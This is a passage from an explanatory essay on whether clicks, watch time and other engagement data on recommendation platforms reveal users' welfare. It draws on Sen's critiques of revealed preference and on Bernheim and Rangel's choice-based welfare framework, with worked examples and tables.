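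An economist could keep the theory by defining the option as the video plus the feed the user expects to see afterward. But that requires knowing what she believes about the algorithm. Hausman makes the same point about Romeo's beliefs. Two people with identical tastes may behave differently because one thinks the app counts likes and the other thinks it counts minutes. Behavior under one algorithm may also be a poor guide to behavior under another.

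Strategic behavior is sometimes better evidence of what people want. A listener who skips a guilty pleasure to keep it out of her recommendations has thought about what she wants to hear in future. A platform that counts the skip as dislike is wrong about whether she likes the song, but it may give her the feed she wants.

Some people click to change what others see. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content for this purpose. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organized to promote books by marginalized authors. Someone who likes a post to help its author may get nothing from the post herself. In the researchers' mathematical model, such campaigns can raise total engagement, so a platform might count a protest against its recommendations as a success.

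### Can engagement pass a consistency test?

A consistency test needs choices that could conflict, and platforms produce few of them. Liu and colleagues note that people rarely replay the same video, so researchers almost never observe the same person and video more than once under the same conditions. Tastes also change with viewing. Someone who watched a crime series last night may want another tonight or may have had enough of crime, and neither choice would be inconsistent. With so few repeated menus, even someone who chooses incoherently might pass the test.

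One solution is to pool many people. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) does this with about 140,000 videos published between 2007 and 2015. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's objective from its behavior. Here, each agent is the group of users who interacted with a category of videos, such as music or news. The researchers classified each video by whether it had more than 10,000 views after one day. They classified the group's response by whether there were at least 100 comments after two days, and by whether likes and dislikes were roughly balanced or one clearly outnumbered the other.

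The test allows for limited attention by assuming that groups learn about a video's popularity only as far as the effort is worthwhile. The groups pass if some utility function and some cost of attention satisfy two conditions. First, given what a group had learned, no other response would have had a higher expected utility. Second, the groups for two categories couldn't have done better overall by exchanging their ways of paying attention.

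Ten of the 18 categories, containing 90 percent of the videos, passed the test. But the test works on pairs of categories, and only 45 of the 153 possible pairs passed. When Hoiles and colleagues required the cost of attention to follow a standard formula, only two categories passed. The pairs that failed the more permissive test did so by small margins, and the fitted utilities predicted commenting behavior with 83 percent accuracy. The researchers conclude that commenting was approximately rational in every category.

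The result is about crowds, since "many comments and more dislikes than likes" combines many people's separate actions and no individual chose it. A utility function that fits this behavior is a useful summary, but it may not measure anyone's welfare. The fitted utilities were higher for commenting on popular videos, even when the response was negative. That describes where people comment, and gives no reason to think that arguing under a popular video makes them better off.

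Data on individuals would remove this problem, but passing the test would still be weak evidence about welfare. On a platform that orders videos by a fixed score, a user who always plays the first one is like Rubinstein and Salant's person who always took the top file. The user's choices are consistent, but an analyst would recover the platform's ranking from them, not the user's.

A pass would still help predict what the user will do next. A failure would not show that the user was worse off, since they might like variety, have changed their mind, or have been trying to train the algorithm.

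### Separating taste from recommendation

If recommendations change what people choose, an analyst can try to measure their effect and subtract it. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, study a person who always chooses from the same menu while the seller recommends different options at different times. They assume that a recommendation adds a bonus to an option's utility and never reduces it.

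This assumption is testable. Suppose someone picks x when the seller recommends y, but picks z when the seller recommends nothing. Under the assumption, withdrawing the recommendation makes y less attractive and leaves x and z unchanged, so the person should still pick x, and no set of utilities and bonuses can explain the switch to z.

The test also works on market shares. Suppose 70 percent of customers choose product a when the seller recommends nothing, and 45 percent do when it recommends either b or c alone. Each recommendation draws away 25 percent of all customers, so the two together can draw away at most 50 percent, leaving at least 20 percent with a. If only 10 percent choose a when the seller recommends both, the customers can't all be maximizing utilities of this kind.

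Zielnicki and colleagues use a similar bonus to study what people watch on Netflix. In simplified form, their model is

utility = taste for the title + bonus if Netflix recommends it + chance

Taste depends on what the person has watched before, and the bonus depends on the title and where it appears on the page. The alternative is to watch nothing on Netflix that day, which has a utility of zero apart from chance. If there were only one title, with a taste term of −3, the probability of choosing it that day would be 4.7 percent in the model, and a bonus of 1.1 would raise that to 13 percent.

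The researchers estimated the model from 35 days of viewing by about two million American users. Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to want them anyway, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of recommendations. The researchers therefore used random variation that the system introduces in order to learn. They tested the model with an experiment that showed some kinds of titles more often and others less. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did watch.

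On Netflix, recommending a title to an average user roughly tripled the probability that they would watch it. But the users Netflix recommends a title to are more likely than average to watch it anyway, and they respond more strongly to the recommendation. According to the model, these two differences account for 93 percent of the gap in viewing probability between targeted users who get the recommendation and average users who don't. Replacing the recommendation system with a list of the most popular titles would reduce engagement by 12 percent.

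This is good evidence that the system matches people with titles they will watch. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about users' welfare, because the same bonus can arise in different ways. A recommendation may tell someone that a film exists, indicate how much they would like it, or save them the effort of looking further. The model represents all of these by one number, although they may benefit the viewer by very different amounts.

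### How the measures compare

Return visits and subscriptions avoid some of these problems, because people can decide whether to come back or keep paying after they have tried the service. Subscriptions also cost money. But both are choices about a whole service. Someone who keeps paying for Netflix reveals little about which of its titles are good for them, since each extra title costs no more money. People may also return because an app sent a notification or because their friends are there, and a subscription that renews automatically may continue without any decision.

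The ratings below are judgments about typical platforms.

| Requirement | Clicks | Watch time | Return visits | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user made a decision | Usually | Doubtful with autoplay | Usually, though habit and notifications play a part | Yes at sign-up, doubtful at automatic renewal |
| The analyst knows what alternatives the user noticed | Rarely | Rarely, and the user hasn't seen the next video | Rarely, since they lie outside the platform | Partly: canceling is one, but rival services may be unknown |
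| The user understood the option | Poorly, before seeing the content | Better, after seeing part of it | Well, if the service hasn't changed | Well at renewal, less well at sign-up |
| The analyst knows the price | No | Minutes are known, but not what they were worth | No | Yes, in money |
| Choices recur under comparable conditions | Rarely for the same item | Rarely for the same item | Often, but alternatives vary | Regularly, but with little variation in price |
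| Tastes stay stable between choices | Doubtful | Doubtful | More likely over short periods | Uncertain over months |
| The user chose the option for itself | Not always: a click can be a message to the algorithm | Not always, for the same reason | Usually, though friends may be the reason | Usually |

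## Why did Sen think that choice does not reveal welfare?

Amartya Sen's main objection to revealed preference was that people act for many reasons, and their own welfare is only one of them. This objection would apply even if a platform had perfect records of which options each user had noticed, what the user believed about them and what the user's time was worth, and even if each user's choices fitted a single ranking.

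In four papers between 1973 and 1997, Sen argued that choice does not reveal welfare. None of them is about online platforms, so the online cases below are extensions of his arguments.

### Choices without motives

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma to show how much an observer has to assume about motives. Two people have committed a serious crime together, but the prosecutor can prove only a minor one. The prosecutor separates them and offers both the same terms:

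| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A: 2 years, B: 2 years | A: 20 years, B: none |
| **A confesses** | A: none, B: 20 years | A: 10 years, B: 10 years |

Suppose prisoners A and B each want only the shortest possible sentence for themselves. If B stays silent, confessing cuts A's sentence from two years to none. If B confesses, confessing cuts A's sentence from twenty years to ten. So A does better by confessing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. But if both confess, each serves ten years, whereas each would serve two if both followed a rule against betraying a partner.

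When the prisoners stay silent, each would still like the shorter sentence that confessing would bring. They are acting as if they had different preferences, so an observer who infers preferences from choices will wrongly conclude that each prefers silence to confession. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, a chapter on Sen's critique of self-interest, notes, as Sen stressed, that players who cooperate because of a moral rule do better by their true preferences. The same silence could also come from affection or fear of revenge. Each motive implies something different about what A wants, and the choice alone doesn't show which is at work.

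Four years later, in *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) argued that revealed preference presumes too little, because there are other ways to learn what people want, such as asking them, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations.

Game theorists usually reply that the numbers in the table are years in prison, and that a proper description of the game would use numbers that reflect everything the prisoners care about. If A would rather serve two years than betray B, then silence is A's best option, and the two are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

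This predicts what A will do well enough, but it is a poor account of welfare. Suppose A stays silent on principle while B confesses, so that A serves twenty years instead of ten. Under the corrected numbers, twenty years counts as the better outcome for A because A chose to stay silent.

The argument also applies to platforms. Two potters who sell through the same app might like each other's posts. Each like brings the recipient extra business worth 3 and takes the giver effort worth 1, so if both do it, each gains 2. Each would gain 3 by receiving likes without returning them, but they think colleagues should return favors. The app treats their likes as evidence that they enjoy pottery videos and fills their feeds with more. Both potters are better off for exchanging likes, but neither gets anything out of watching the videos, and seeing more of them only means more work.

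Two shopkeepers can buy from each other for the same reason, so this objection also applies to purchases. It applies more strongly to likes and shares, because other people see them and may expect them.

### Sympathy and commitment

*Rational Fools*, which began as a 1976 lecture at Oxford, opens with the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 claim that every agent acts only from self-interest. Sen objects that the theory of revealed preference makes this true by definition, because anyone whose choices are consistent counts as maximizing their own utility, whether they are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist".

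A single ranking therefore has to represent how well off each option would leave a person, what they think they ought to do, and what they will do. Suppose someone would enjoy a concert more than a visit to a sick aunt, but thinks the visit is the right thing to do and goes. The concert ranks first by welfare, but the visit ranks first by choice and by moral judgment. Sen wrote that a person who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

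Sen then distinguishes two ways that concern for others can affect a choice. Sympathy means that another person's situation affects one's own welfare, as when someone becomes ill from knowing that people are being tortured. Commitment means acting for a reason other than one's own welfare, as when someone is no worse off for knowing about the torture but thinks it is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it.

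Sympathy barely weakens the link between choice and welfare. Someone who gives money because other people's hunger distresses them will feel better when those people eat, and Sen calls such behavior egoistic in an important sense. But people act from commitment, on Sen's first definition, when they choose something they expect to leave them worse off than another available option. An observer who assumes that the chosen option is better for them will then rank the two options in the wrong order.

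Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A invites boy B to choose, and B takes the large apple. A is annoyed. B asks which apple A would have taken, and A says the small one. B answers that A has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. B would be right if A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because B's pleasure in the large one would have pleased him. But A's annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of politeness, even though doing so would have left him worse off.

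Sen also gives a broader definition, under which people can act from commitment even when the act is best for them, provided they would still have done it in some case where it wasn't. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that commitment is distinguished by the reason for the choice rather than by the welfare the chooser expects from it. A committed choice may well be good for the chooser, but an observer can't infer that from the choice alone.

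Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, sets out three assumptions that Sen later distinguished:

- A person's welfare depends only on their own consumption and circumstances.
- Their only goal is their own welfare.
- Their choices serve only their own goals.

Sen distinguished three assumptions about self-interest: a person's welfare depends only on their own consumption, their only goal is their own welfare, and their choices serve only their own goals. Economists have become used to dropping the first to make room for sympathy, but inferring welfare from choice depends on the other two. Sen came to regard the third as the most doubtful. Sen's later paper *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality* argues that people can reasonably follow rules that take them beyond their own goals, because living among others gives them reasons to consider other people's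 goals too.

Three people who each spend twenty minutes reading about a famine could have three different motives, which Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, find in Sen's paper. The first finds the politics of food aid fascinating. The second is worried about the victims and keeps reading in the hope that help has arrived. The third would much rather watch a comedy, and would be in a better mood afterwards, but thinks that citizens ought to know what their government is doing abroad.

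All three readers leave the same entry in the log. An economist who infers that the reading was worth each reader's time will be right about the first, probably right about the second and wrong about the third. If the site then shows the third reader more famine reports, it may be giving her what she thinks she should read, but its operators can't tell from the log what makes her life go better.

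Shoppers also act from commitment, as when someone pays extra for coffee from a cooperative. But Sen thought that commitment would seldom matter when people buy goods for themselves, and treated boycotts of South African avocados as an exotic exception. People often read the news, sign petitions and pass on a friend's appeal because they feel they should, so commitment makes it harder to infer welfare from engagement than from grocery purchases. The argument has less force for someone watching prank videos alone.

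### Do people prefer what they do from duty?

Hausman's account seems to avoid the problem Sen raised, because it defines preference as an overall comparison that already includes a person's commitments. Sen described commitment as choosing against one's preferences. On Hausman's account, the third reader prefers the famine report to the comedy, all things considered, so she is not choosing against her preferences.

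This seems right as a point about the word "preference", and it suits economists who want to explain behavior, since duty and enjoyment both affect what people do. But it doesn't justify inferring welfare from choice. Once preferences include duties, satisfying them is no longer the same as benefiting the person who has them, as Hausman accepts. The gap that Sen found between choice and preference now lies between preference and welfare, so inferring the third reader's welfare from her log still requires a further argument.

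Peacock reports that Hausman considers an action sympathetic in Sen's sense only if the person expects to benefit from it. Peacock points out that expecting a benefit is different from aiming at one. A man who helps a friend may know that he will feel good afterwards and still be doing it for the friend.

Peacock also observes that sympathy needn't involve any action, since a person can simply be glad to learn that someone else is better off. On Peacock's reading of Sen, this gladness counts as sympathy only if the other person really is better off, because sympathy connects one person's welfare with another's. Someone cheered by a staged video of an animal rescue has a pleasant feeling that rests on a false belief, but their watch time is the same as for a real rescue.

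### The last apple

Sen's third argument, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), is that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

In the best-known example, a fruit basket holds one apple when it reaches a dinner guest. She would like the apple, but she takes nothing because taking the last one would look greedy. If there had been two, she would have taken one. In the second example, as Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) tell it in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, a woman accepts when a man she met a few hours ago suggests coffee. If he adds that they could also smoke marijuana together, she goes home.

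| | Shorter menu | She takes | Longer menu | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | Apple 1, nothing | Nothing | Apple 1, apple 2, nothing | Apple 1 |
| Invitation | Coffee, going home | Coffee | Coffee, marijuana, going home | Going home |

Both women violate contraction consistency, the counterpart of WARP for menus. The guest takes apple 1 when apple 2 is also on the menu and leaves it when apple 2 is gone. The other woman goes home when marijuana is on offer and stays when it isn't. Neither is being foolish, and anyone who knows their reasons can see that each has the same aims throughout.

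Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the menu matters in different ways in the two cases. The guest's rule of politeness refers to the menu, since whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the basket. The woman with the invitation has no such rule. She cares what sort of man she is having coffee with, and she learns something about that from his second suggestion.

A case similar to the invitation can arise online. Suppose that on Monday an app offers an exercise video to a user with a sore back, and she watches it instead of closing the app. On Tuesday the app shows her the same video next to one that promises to cure arthritis with onions, and she closes the app because she now doubts its health advice. An analyst who ignores the onion video would find that she preferred the exercise video to leaving on Monday, but preferred leaving to the exercise video on Tuesday.

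Menu dependence is a more serious problem for clicks than for purchases. A shelf of quack remedies may put a customer off buying aspirin, but a shop's shelves change little from week to week, and the shopkeeper knows what was on them. A feed shows a new menu every few seconds, and an analyst may have no record of it.

### What it costs to restore consistency

A defender of the standard theory can say that Sen has described the options badly. To a polite guest, "the last apple" and "an apple when another remains" are different options. She prefers taking an apple when another remains to taking no apple, and prefers taking no apple to taking the last one. All her choices fit that ranking.

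Bhattacharyya and colleagues generalize this idea. They treat an item as the same option on two menus unless it differs in a way that the chooser's standards refer to. They prove that choices that pass a consistency test under the old descriptions also pass under the new ones, and that some choices that failed now pass.

It is hard to know how much of the menu to include in an option's description. If the analyst includes the whole menu, the guest chooses "an apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears". No option then appears on more than one menu, so no two choices can conflict. The consistency conditions hold whatever anybody chooses, so no choice can refute a theory that was meant to be testable.

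A sensible description falls between the crude one and the immune one. It separates the last apple from other apples and ignores the color of the basket. But the analyst can find it only by knowing that the guest cares about greed and doesn't care about baskets, which is the outside information Sen said was necessary. Bhattacharyya and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and their method removes the inconsistency without weakening Sen's argument.

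Bossert and Suzumura propose a different repair. They remove the options that good manners forbid and then test the choices made from the rest. This works for a guest who always obeys those manners. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that manners are only one consideration. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, even though they would leave the last pear.

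Perhaps we can measure from a person's choices how far they depart from a single ranking. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, count the fewest rankings needed to explain the choices if different rankings may apply to different menus. A diner who orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs, needs two. The frog's legs suggest a good kitchen, so the diner applies one ranking when they are on the menu and another when they are not. With N options, nobody needs more than N − 1 rankings, but as N grows, almost every possible pattern of choice needs that many, and an explanation with so many rankings explains very little.

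The number of rankings needed to explain a person's choices is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the right explanation. Kalai and colleagues discuss Sen's example of a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If slices can come in eight sizes, explaining this habit takes three rankings, even though the guest has one simple policy of eating as much cake as possible without looking greedy. Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that economists should correct a description of the options that leaves out the person's motives, even when the choices already look consistent.

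Some recent defenders of revealed preference accept this drawback. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory*, concedes that economists need some facts about people's minds to describe the options, but argues that they can still treat preferences themselves as patterns in behavior. Vredenburgh's *Unificationist defence of revealed preferences* defends the theory as a way of explaining choices by showing that many of them fit one pattern, without claiming to identify their causes. Beck distinguishes three strategies for rehabilitating the theory and rejects all of them.

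Thoma's concession seems reasonable, and it may be enough for economists who study demand. But as with Norma and the yellow box, a pattern in what the third reader opens gives no reason to think that famine reports are good for her.

In *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, Kolmar (2026) makes the much larger claim, on related grounds, that nobody can infer welfare from behavior without taking a view on what people ought to value. Behavior leaves five matters open, including how to divide up the options, which preferences to count, what rule leads from preferences to choices, and how getting what one prefers translates into experience. People's unfamiliarity with new options makes the problem worse. An economist has to settle all this to get a ranking by welfare, and Kolmar holds that doing so brings in claims about what is good for people regardless of their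 own attitudes.

The division of options doesn't establish Kolmar's conclusion by itself. An economist could ask the dinner guest whether it matters to her that the apple is the last one, and follow her answer. That goes beyond her choices, but it still defers to her. The conclusion is harder to avoid when the economist then has to say whether leaving the apple made her better off or was a small sacrifice, because her ranking is the same either way.

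Both problems arise when a platform records a share. Suppose a user shares a friend's dull appeal for a school roof out of loyalty, and ignores a livelier appeal from a stranger. Her behavior looks erratic if the option is described as "an appeal for a school", but makes sense if it is described as "an appeal from this friend". But engineers could keep adding details, such as the hour, the device and the previous post, until their description fit any log. And even the description that mentions the friend wouldn't show whether sharing the appeal made her better off.

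### Choosing and being given

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen argued that people care about how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. For example, a guest at a garden party sees the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she won't hurry over and take it herself. Osmani explains that the chair she ends up in is the culmination outcome, while the comprehensive outcome also includes how she came to sit there.

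Suppose sitting in the good chair is worth 3 more to her than sitting in a plain one, but the embarrassment of taking it herself would make her worse off by 4. Taking it would leave her worse off by 1 overall, so she sits in a plain chair. An observer who infers her welfare from that choice concludes that the plain chair is better for her. But a host deciding where to seat her should pick the good one, which would leave her better off by 3 because she wouldn't have to take it herself.

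The obvious response is to rank comprehensive outcomes, with "good chair, from the host" first, "plain chair" second and "good chair, taken" third. Sen has no objection to this, and thinks that a rational person can maximize over such outcomes. But it creates a bigger problem here than it did with the apple. The host wants to know how the guest ranks being given the good chair, and her choices of chairs can't reveal this because in that outcome she doesn't choose. Asking her to choose whether the host should seat her doesn't help either, because she may find asking for the good chair just as embarrassing as taking it.

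Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky take up this difficulty in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*. They argue that the standard approach runs into fundamental trouble when choosing itself makes people feel guilty, proud or anxious. They propose describing options by the sensations they produce, including those that come from choosing. This allows an economist to compare taking a chair with being given one, but only after finding out what people feel, which a list of their choices doesn't show.

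Platforms select things for people all day, while retailers seldom put goods into a customer's basket unasked, so platforms are in the host's position far more often. This can count in a platform's favor, since someone who would be ashamed to search for news of a celebrity's divorce may enjoy it when it turns up, and not searching for it doesn't show that it was unwelcome. But selecting for people can also count against the platform. If an app offered to share every appeal from a user's friends automatically, the school would reach as many people as before, but the user who shared the appeal out of loyalty wanted to stand by her friend, and the app can't do that for her.

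## How can economists decide which choices count?

Sen's dinner guest takes an apple from one basket and refuses it from another, and a rule of good manners explains both choices. Behavioral economists have found many conflicting choices that no such rule explains. For example, when an employer raises the default contribution to a pension plan, employees contribute much more, although they could have chosen the higher amount before. An economist who uses their choices to judge how much saving is good for them gets a different answer under each default.

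*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to draw conclusions about welfare without first explaining why people's choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel use the choices themselves as a guide to welfare, and accept a conclusion only if none of the choices that count contradicts it. Other economists try to infer a true preference that the conflicting choices distort.

### A menu and a frame

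They describe a choice situation as a menu plus an ancillary condition, which is any feature of the situation that can change the choice without being part of the options, such as a default, the time of choosing, or an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. Rubinstein and Salant independently developed a similar notation and call these conditions "frames." In their example of the two job candidates, the alphabetical order of the files is a frame.

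Suppose an app can show a user a long article, a short clip or a piece of spam at eight on Tuesday evening. In some weeks she decides on Monday evening by setting a queue. In others she decides on Tuesday, in a feed where clips start by themselves. She chooses as follows:

| Menu | Queue set the evening before | Autoplay feed |
|---|---|---|
| Article, clip, spam | Article | Clip |
| Article, clip | Article | Clip |
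| Article, spam | Article | Article |
| Clip, spam | Clip | Clip |

Within either column she follows a fixed ranking. The conflict appears only when an analyst compares the columns.

Bernheim and Rangel distinguish frames from features of the options by asking whether a condition would change if someone else chose for the person. A car's color is the same whoever chooses it, so color is a feature of the car. Likewise, the article's length is a feature of the article. But if the app chose for her, the option would no longer be "chosen by her on Monday," and she would no longer have to make the effort of stopping a clip that has already started. Both conditions therefore belong to the frame.

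An analyst could remove the conflict by treating "the article, chosen by her on Monday" and "the article, chosen by her on Tuesday" as different options. But an app that picks for her can provide only a third option, "the article, chosen by the app". She has never had the chance to choose that option, so the app could not use her choices as a guide.

Her condition while she reads or watches is not part of the frame. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as relevant to welfare because it affects what a meal is worth. In the same way, her tiredness on Tuesday evening affects what the article is worth. Her tiredness on Monday evening, when she is only choosing, is part of the frame. Bernheim gives the similar example of Norman, who orders lunch a week ahead and may order something different depending on whether he has just eaten.

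As Bernheim acknowledges, the method works best if people care about the act of choosing only for what it gets them. The guest at Sen's garden party also cares about the act itself, so an analyst who treats it as a frame would rank the plain chair above the comfortable one. A host who followed that ranking would give her the plain chair, although she would rather be given the comfortable one.

### The relation P*

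The analyst next decides which choice situations to take guidance from. Bernheim and Rangel call these the welfare-relevant domain. Let C(X, d) be what the person chooses from menu X in frame d. The unambiguous choice relation, P*, is then

x P* y if, for every situation (X, d) in the domain with both x and y on the menu, y is not in C(X, d)

In words, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

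Suppose both columns of the table are in the domain. The user never picks spam, so P* ranks both the article and the clip above it. She picks the article over the clip in the queue but the clip in the feed, so P* doesn't rank those two against each other. One may still be much better for her, but her choices don't show which.

If the analyst drops the autoplay column, the user never picks the clip when the article is available, so the article ranks first, the clip second and spam third. If the analyst drops the queue column instead, the clip ranks first. As long as the remaining situations still cover every menu, dropping some can't remove a ranking, but it can add one by removing the only choice that contradicted it.

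A ranking that went in circles would be useless for choosing a best option. P* can't go in circles, provided that the domain includes every finite menu in at least one frame and that the person always chooses something. Suppose there were a circle:

x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃, …, xₙ₋₁ P* xₙ, and xₙ P* x₁

If all n options are on one menu, the person must choose one of them. But each option has another ranked above it in the circle, and that higher option is also on the menu, so by the definition of P* she never chooses the lower one. She therefore chooses nothing, which contradicts the assumption.

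The diner who takes fish over pasta, pasta over steak and steak over fish shows why the full menu matters. If the domain contains only those three choices, P* goes in a circle. If the analyst adds the menu with all three dishes, and the diner takes the fish, steak no longer ranks above fish and the circle disappears. Fish still ranks above pasta, and pasta above steak. An ordinary ranking would then have to put fish above steak, but P* leaves the two unranked. The relation that Rubinstein and Salant proposed, as Bernheim and Rangel describe it, uses only choices between two options, so it would still go in a circle for this diner.

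Economists could handle conflicting choices in other ways, but Bernheim showed that only P* meets three requirements:

- The criterion has no circles.
- It ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available.
- It never implies that someone could have done better than an option she chose, if that choice is in the domain.

Under the second requirement, the criterion must include every ranking in P*, and under the third, it can't add any others. If P* doesn't rank x above y, the person chose y at least once when x was available, so ranking x above y would overrule that choice. An analyst who counts both the queue and the feed therefore can't put the article first without breaking one of the requirements.

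P* depends on what a person would choose from every menu in the domain, and a platform's log contains only a few of those menus, so platforms need to be careful about concluding that someone would never choose one option over another. Suppose an app once showed the user a documentary next to the clip, and she picked the clip. The log contains no case of her choosing the documentary over the clip, but one evening is too little evidence that she never would. An analyst who assumed so could rank the clip above the documentary when her choices from other menus would leave the two unranked.

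### Monday's choice or Tuesday's

Bernheim and Rangel discuss the same kind of reversal and give an argument for each choice. Someone choosing the day before is away from temptation, which favors Monday's choice. But people may think too abstractly in advance and appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, which favors Tuesday's. They conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

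Asking the user which choice should count doesn't help, because her answer is another choice, made in a new situation with its own frame, as Bernheim and Rangel point out. She may accept an offer from the app on Monday to lock the queue, and may also accept an offer on Tuesday to unlock it, when the clip is one tap away.

Bernheim argues that the far-sighted choice isn't necessarily the right one. He notes that many cultures value living in the moment and that, according to popular wisdom, people on their deathbeds don't wish they had spent more time at the office. He wonders whether economists who treat far-sighted choices as the general standard of welfare are "successful workaholics believing that everyone else ought to be more like them". Someone who sticks to her plan to read about the water supply every evening, and never watches anything funny, may not be living better than someone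 who gives in and watches a funny clip.

### When is a choice a mistake?

By 2016 Bernheim disagreed with some of what he had written with Rangel. He kept P* but gave a new account of which choices belong in the domain. Under this account, an analyst should defer to people's judgments about ends, and to their judgments about means if they understand what the means will lead to.

Deciding which choices count requires a definition of a mistake. Economists often define one as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, but that is circular if they also infer those preferences from her non-mistaken choices. Bernheim avoids this by defining a mistake as a choice in which the person misread her options or their consequences, given the information she had, and would have picked something else from the same menu if she had understood them correctly.

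His clearest case is the American visitor to London who looks left and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. The visitor knows which side the British drive on but isn't using that knowledge, and would probably thank anyone who pulled them back. Norma's choice of the yellow box is a mistake for the same reason, since she would have taken the apples if she had remembered what it held. If she had preferred pears, she would have been just as confused, but her choice would not have been a mistake.

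Regret alone doesn't meet the definition. Norma might open the yellow box and say she wishes she had picked the red one. She may only have changed her mind, and Bernheim sees no reason to favor her later view over her earlier one. If she says instead that she thought the box held bananas, she has identified a false belief. A platform that asks users whether they regret the past hour therefore learns less than one that asks what they expected from it.

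Under this definition, either of the user's two choices could be a mistake. Suppose she picked the clip thinking playback would stop after it, but the feed kept playing and she watched for two hours. If she would have picked the article had she known, the analyst can drop her choice in the feed. Or suppose that on Monday she forgot about her Tuesday swimming class, which always leaves her too tired to read. If she would have queued the clip had she remembered, Monday's choice was the mistake, and the clip ranks above the article. If she understood her options on both evenings, both choices stay in the domain, and the analyst cannot rank the article against the clip.

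Even then, her choices may put limits on how much something is worth to her. In Bernheim's example, a person would accept between $3 and $5 for the same object, depending on the frame. If the analyst should defer to the choices made in all those frames, the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person. A program that provides it for $2 is worthwhile and one that costs $6 is not, but at $4 the answer is unclear. If the analyst finds that the person was confused in every frame that produced a price above $3.50, the upper limit falls to $3.50 and the $4 program is not worthwhile.

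### Which engagement data survive?

An analyst who wants to drop a choice needs evidence of both conditions. Suppose an app describes the same series to a user in two ways, as "twelve 20-minute episodes" and as "four hours of viewing". She accepts the first offer and declines the second. The frame has affected her choice, but she may have understood both descriptions. The phrase "four hours" may have made her think of other things she could do with an evening. If the app asks her how long twelve episodes will take and she says two hours, her answer is evidence that she misunderstood the first offer, and the analyst can drop that choice.

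Researchers can easily call a choice a mistake without showing that it was one. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when stores posted prices that included sales tax than when the tax appeared only at the register. They treated the purchases made without the posted tax as mistakes. Bernheim objects that their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Shoppers may have forgotten it in the aisle, which would support the conclusion, but seeing it on the label may instead have made them resent paying money to the government. Similarly, if a screen-time counter makes people put their phones down, that doesn't prove that their earlier use was a mistake.

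Better knowledge doesn't guarantee better choices either. In an experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, a lesson on compound interest greatly improved participants' understanding and moved their valuations of investments in the right direction. Yet their decisions were no better overall, because they responded to the lesson's motivational language rather than its substance. Some people who had not been undervaluing the investments presumably raised their valuations too. Similarly, a warning that makes every user watch less could worsen the choices of those who had not been watching too much.

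The table applies Bernheim's definition to common kinds of engagement.

| Behavior | Possible misunderstanding | When to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on a headline | What the article contains | If an accurate headline would have changed the choice |
| Buying before a false countdown ends | How long the offer will last | If the buyer would otherwise have waited or declined |
| Picking the first item in a list | What the later items were | If the user would have picked another after reading them |
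| Staying on an autoplay feed | How long the session will last | If the user would have stopped given a correct estimate |
| Replaying a familiar song | Probably none | Rarely |
| Returning to a familiar app | How the visit will go | If the user's forecast is wrong and a correct one would have kept them away |

For lists, Bernheim suggests looking for evidence about attention, such as eye-tracking, or finding a frame that avoids the problem. If people favor the first item in long lists but not when they compare two items, an analyst can rely on the paired choices alone. A platform could follow this advice by occasionally showing a user two familiar items side by side and asking which to play. The answers would be better evidence than choices from a feed, though there would be far fewer of them.

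This test excludes less engagement than many critics of platforms might expect. A user who knows that she will still be scrolling at midnight and how she will feel in the morning hasn't misunderstood anything, so her choice counts, though she may wish she had more self-control. Her decision the day before to use a self-control device that closes the app at ten also counts. Because the two choices conflict, P* leaves scrolling until midnight and stopping at ten unranked.

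Bernheim makes an exception for addiction to substances. Part of the brain learns how well a cue, such as the sight of a bar, predicts a reward. Addictive substances make this system exaggerate the connection, so people who choose when such cues are present misjudge what they will get. Bernheim warns that this evidence doesn't apply to every lapse of self-control. Decarolis and Risco (2026) report that the European Commission preliminarily found in February that TikTok's addictive design broke EU law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay and push recommendations. To exclude the resulting engagement on Bernheim's grounds, an analyst would need to show that notifications and feeds distort users' expectations in a comparable way, rather than just call the design addictive.

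The test also doesn't solve Sen's problem. The reader who opens famine reports out of duty understands what she is choosing and would choose it again, so her clicks pass the test even though she isn't choosing for her own benefit.

### Does the criterion rank enough?

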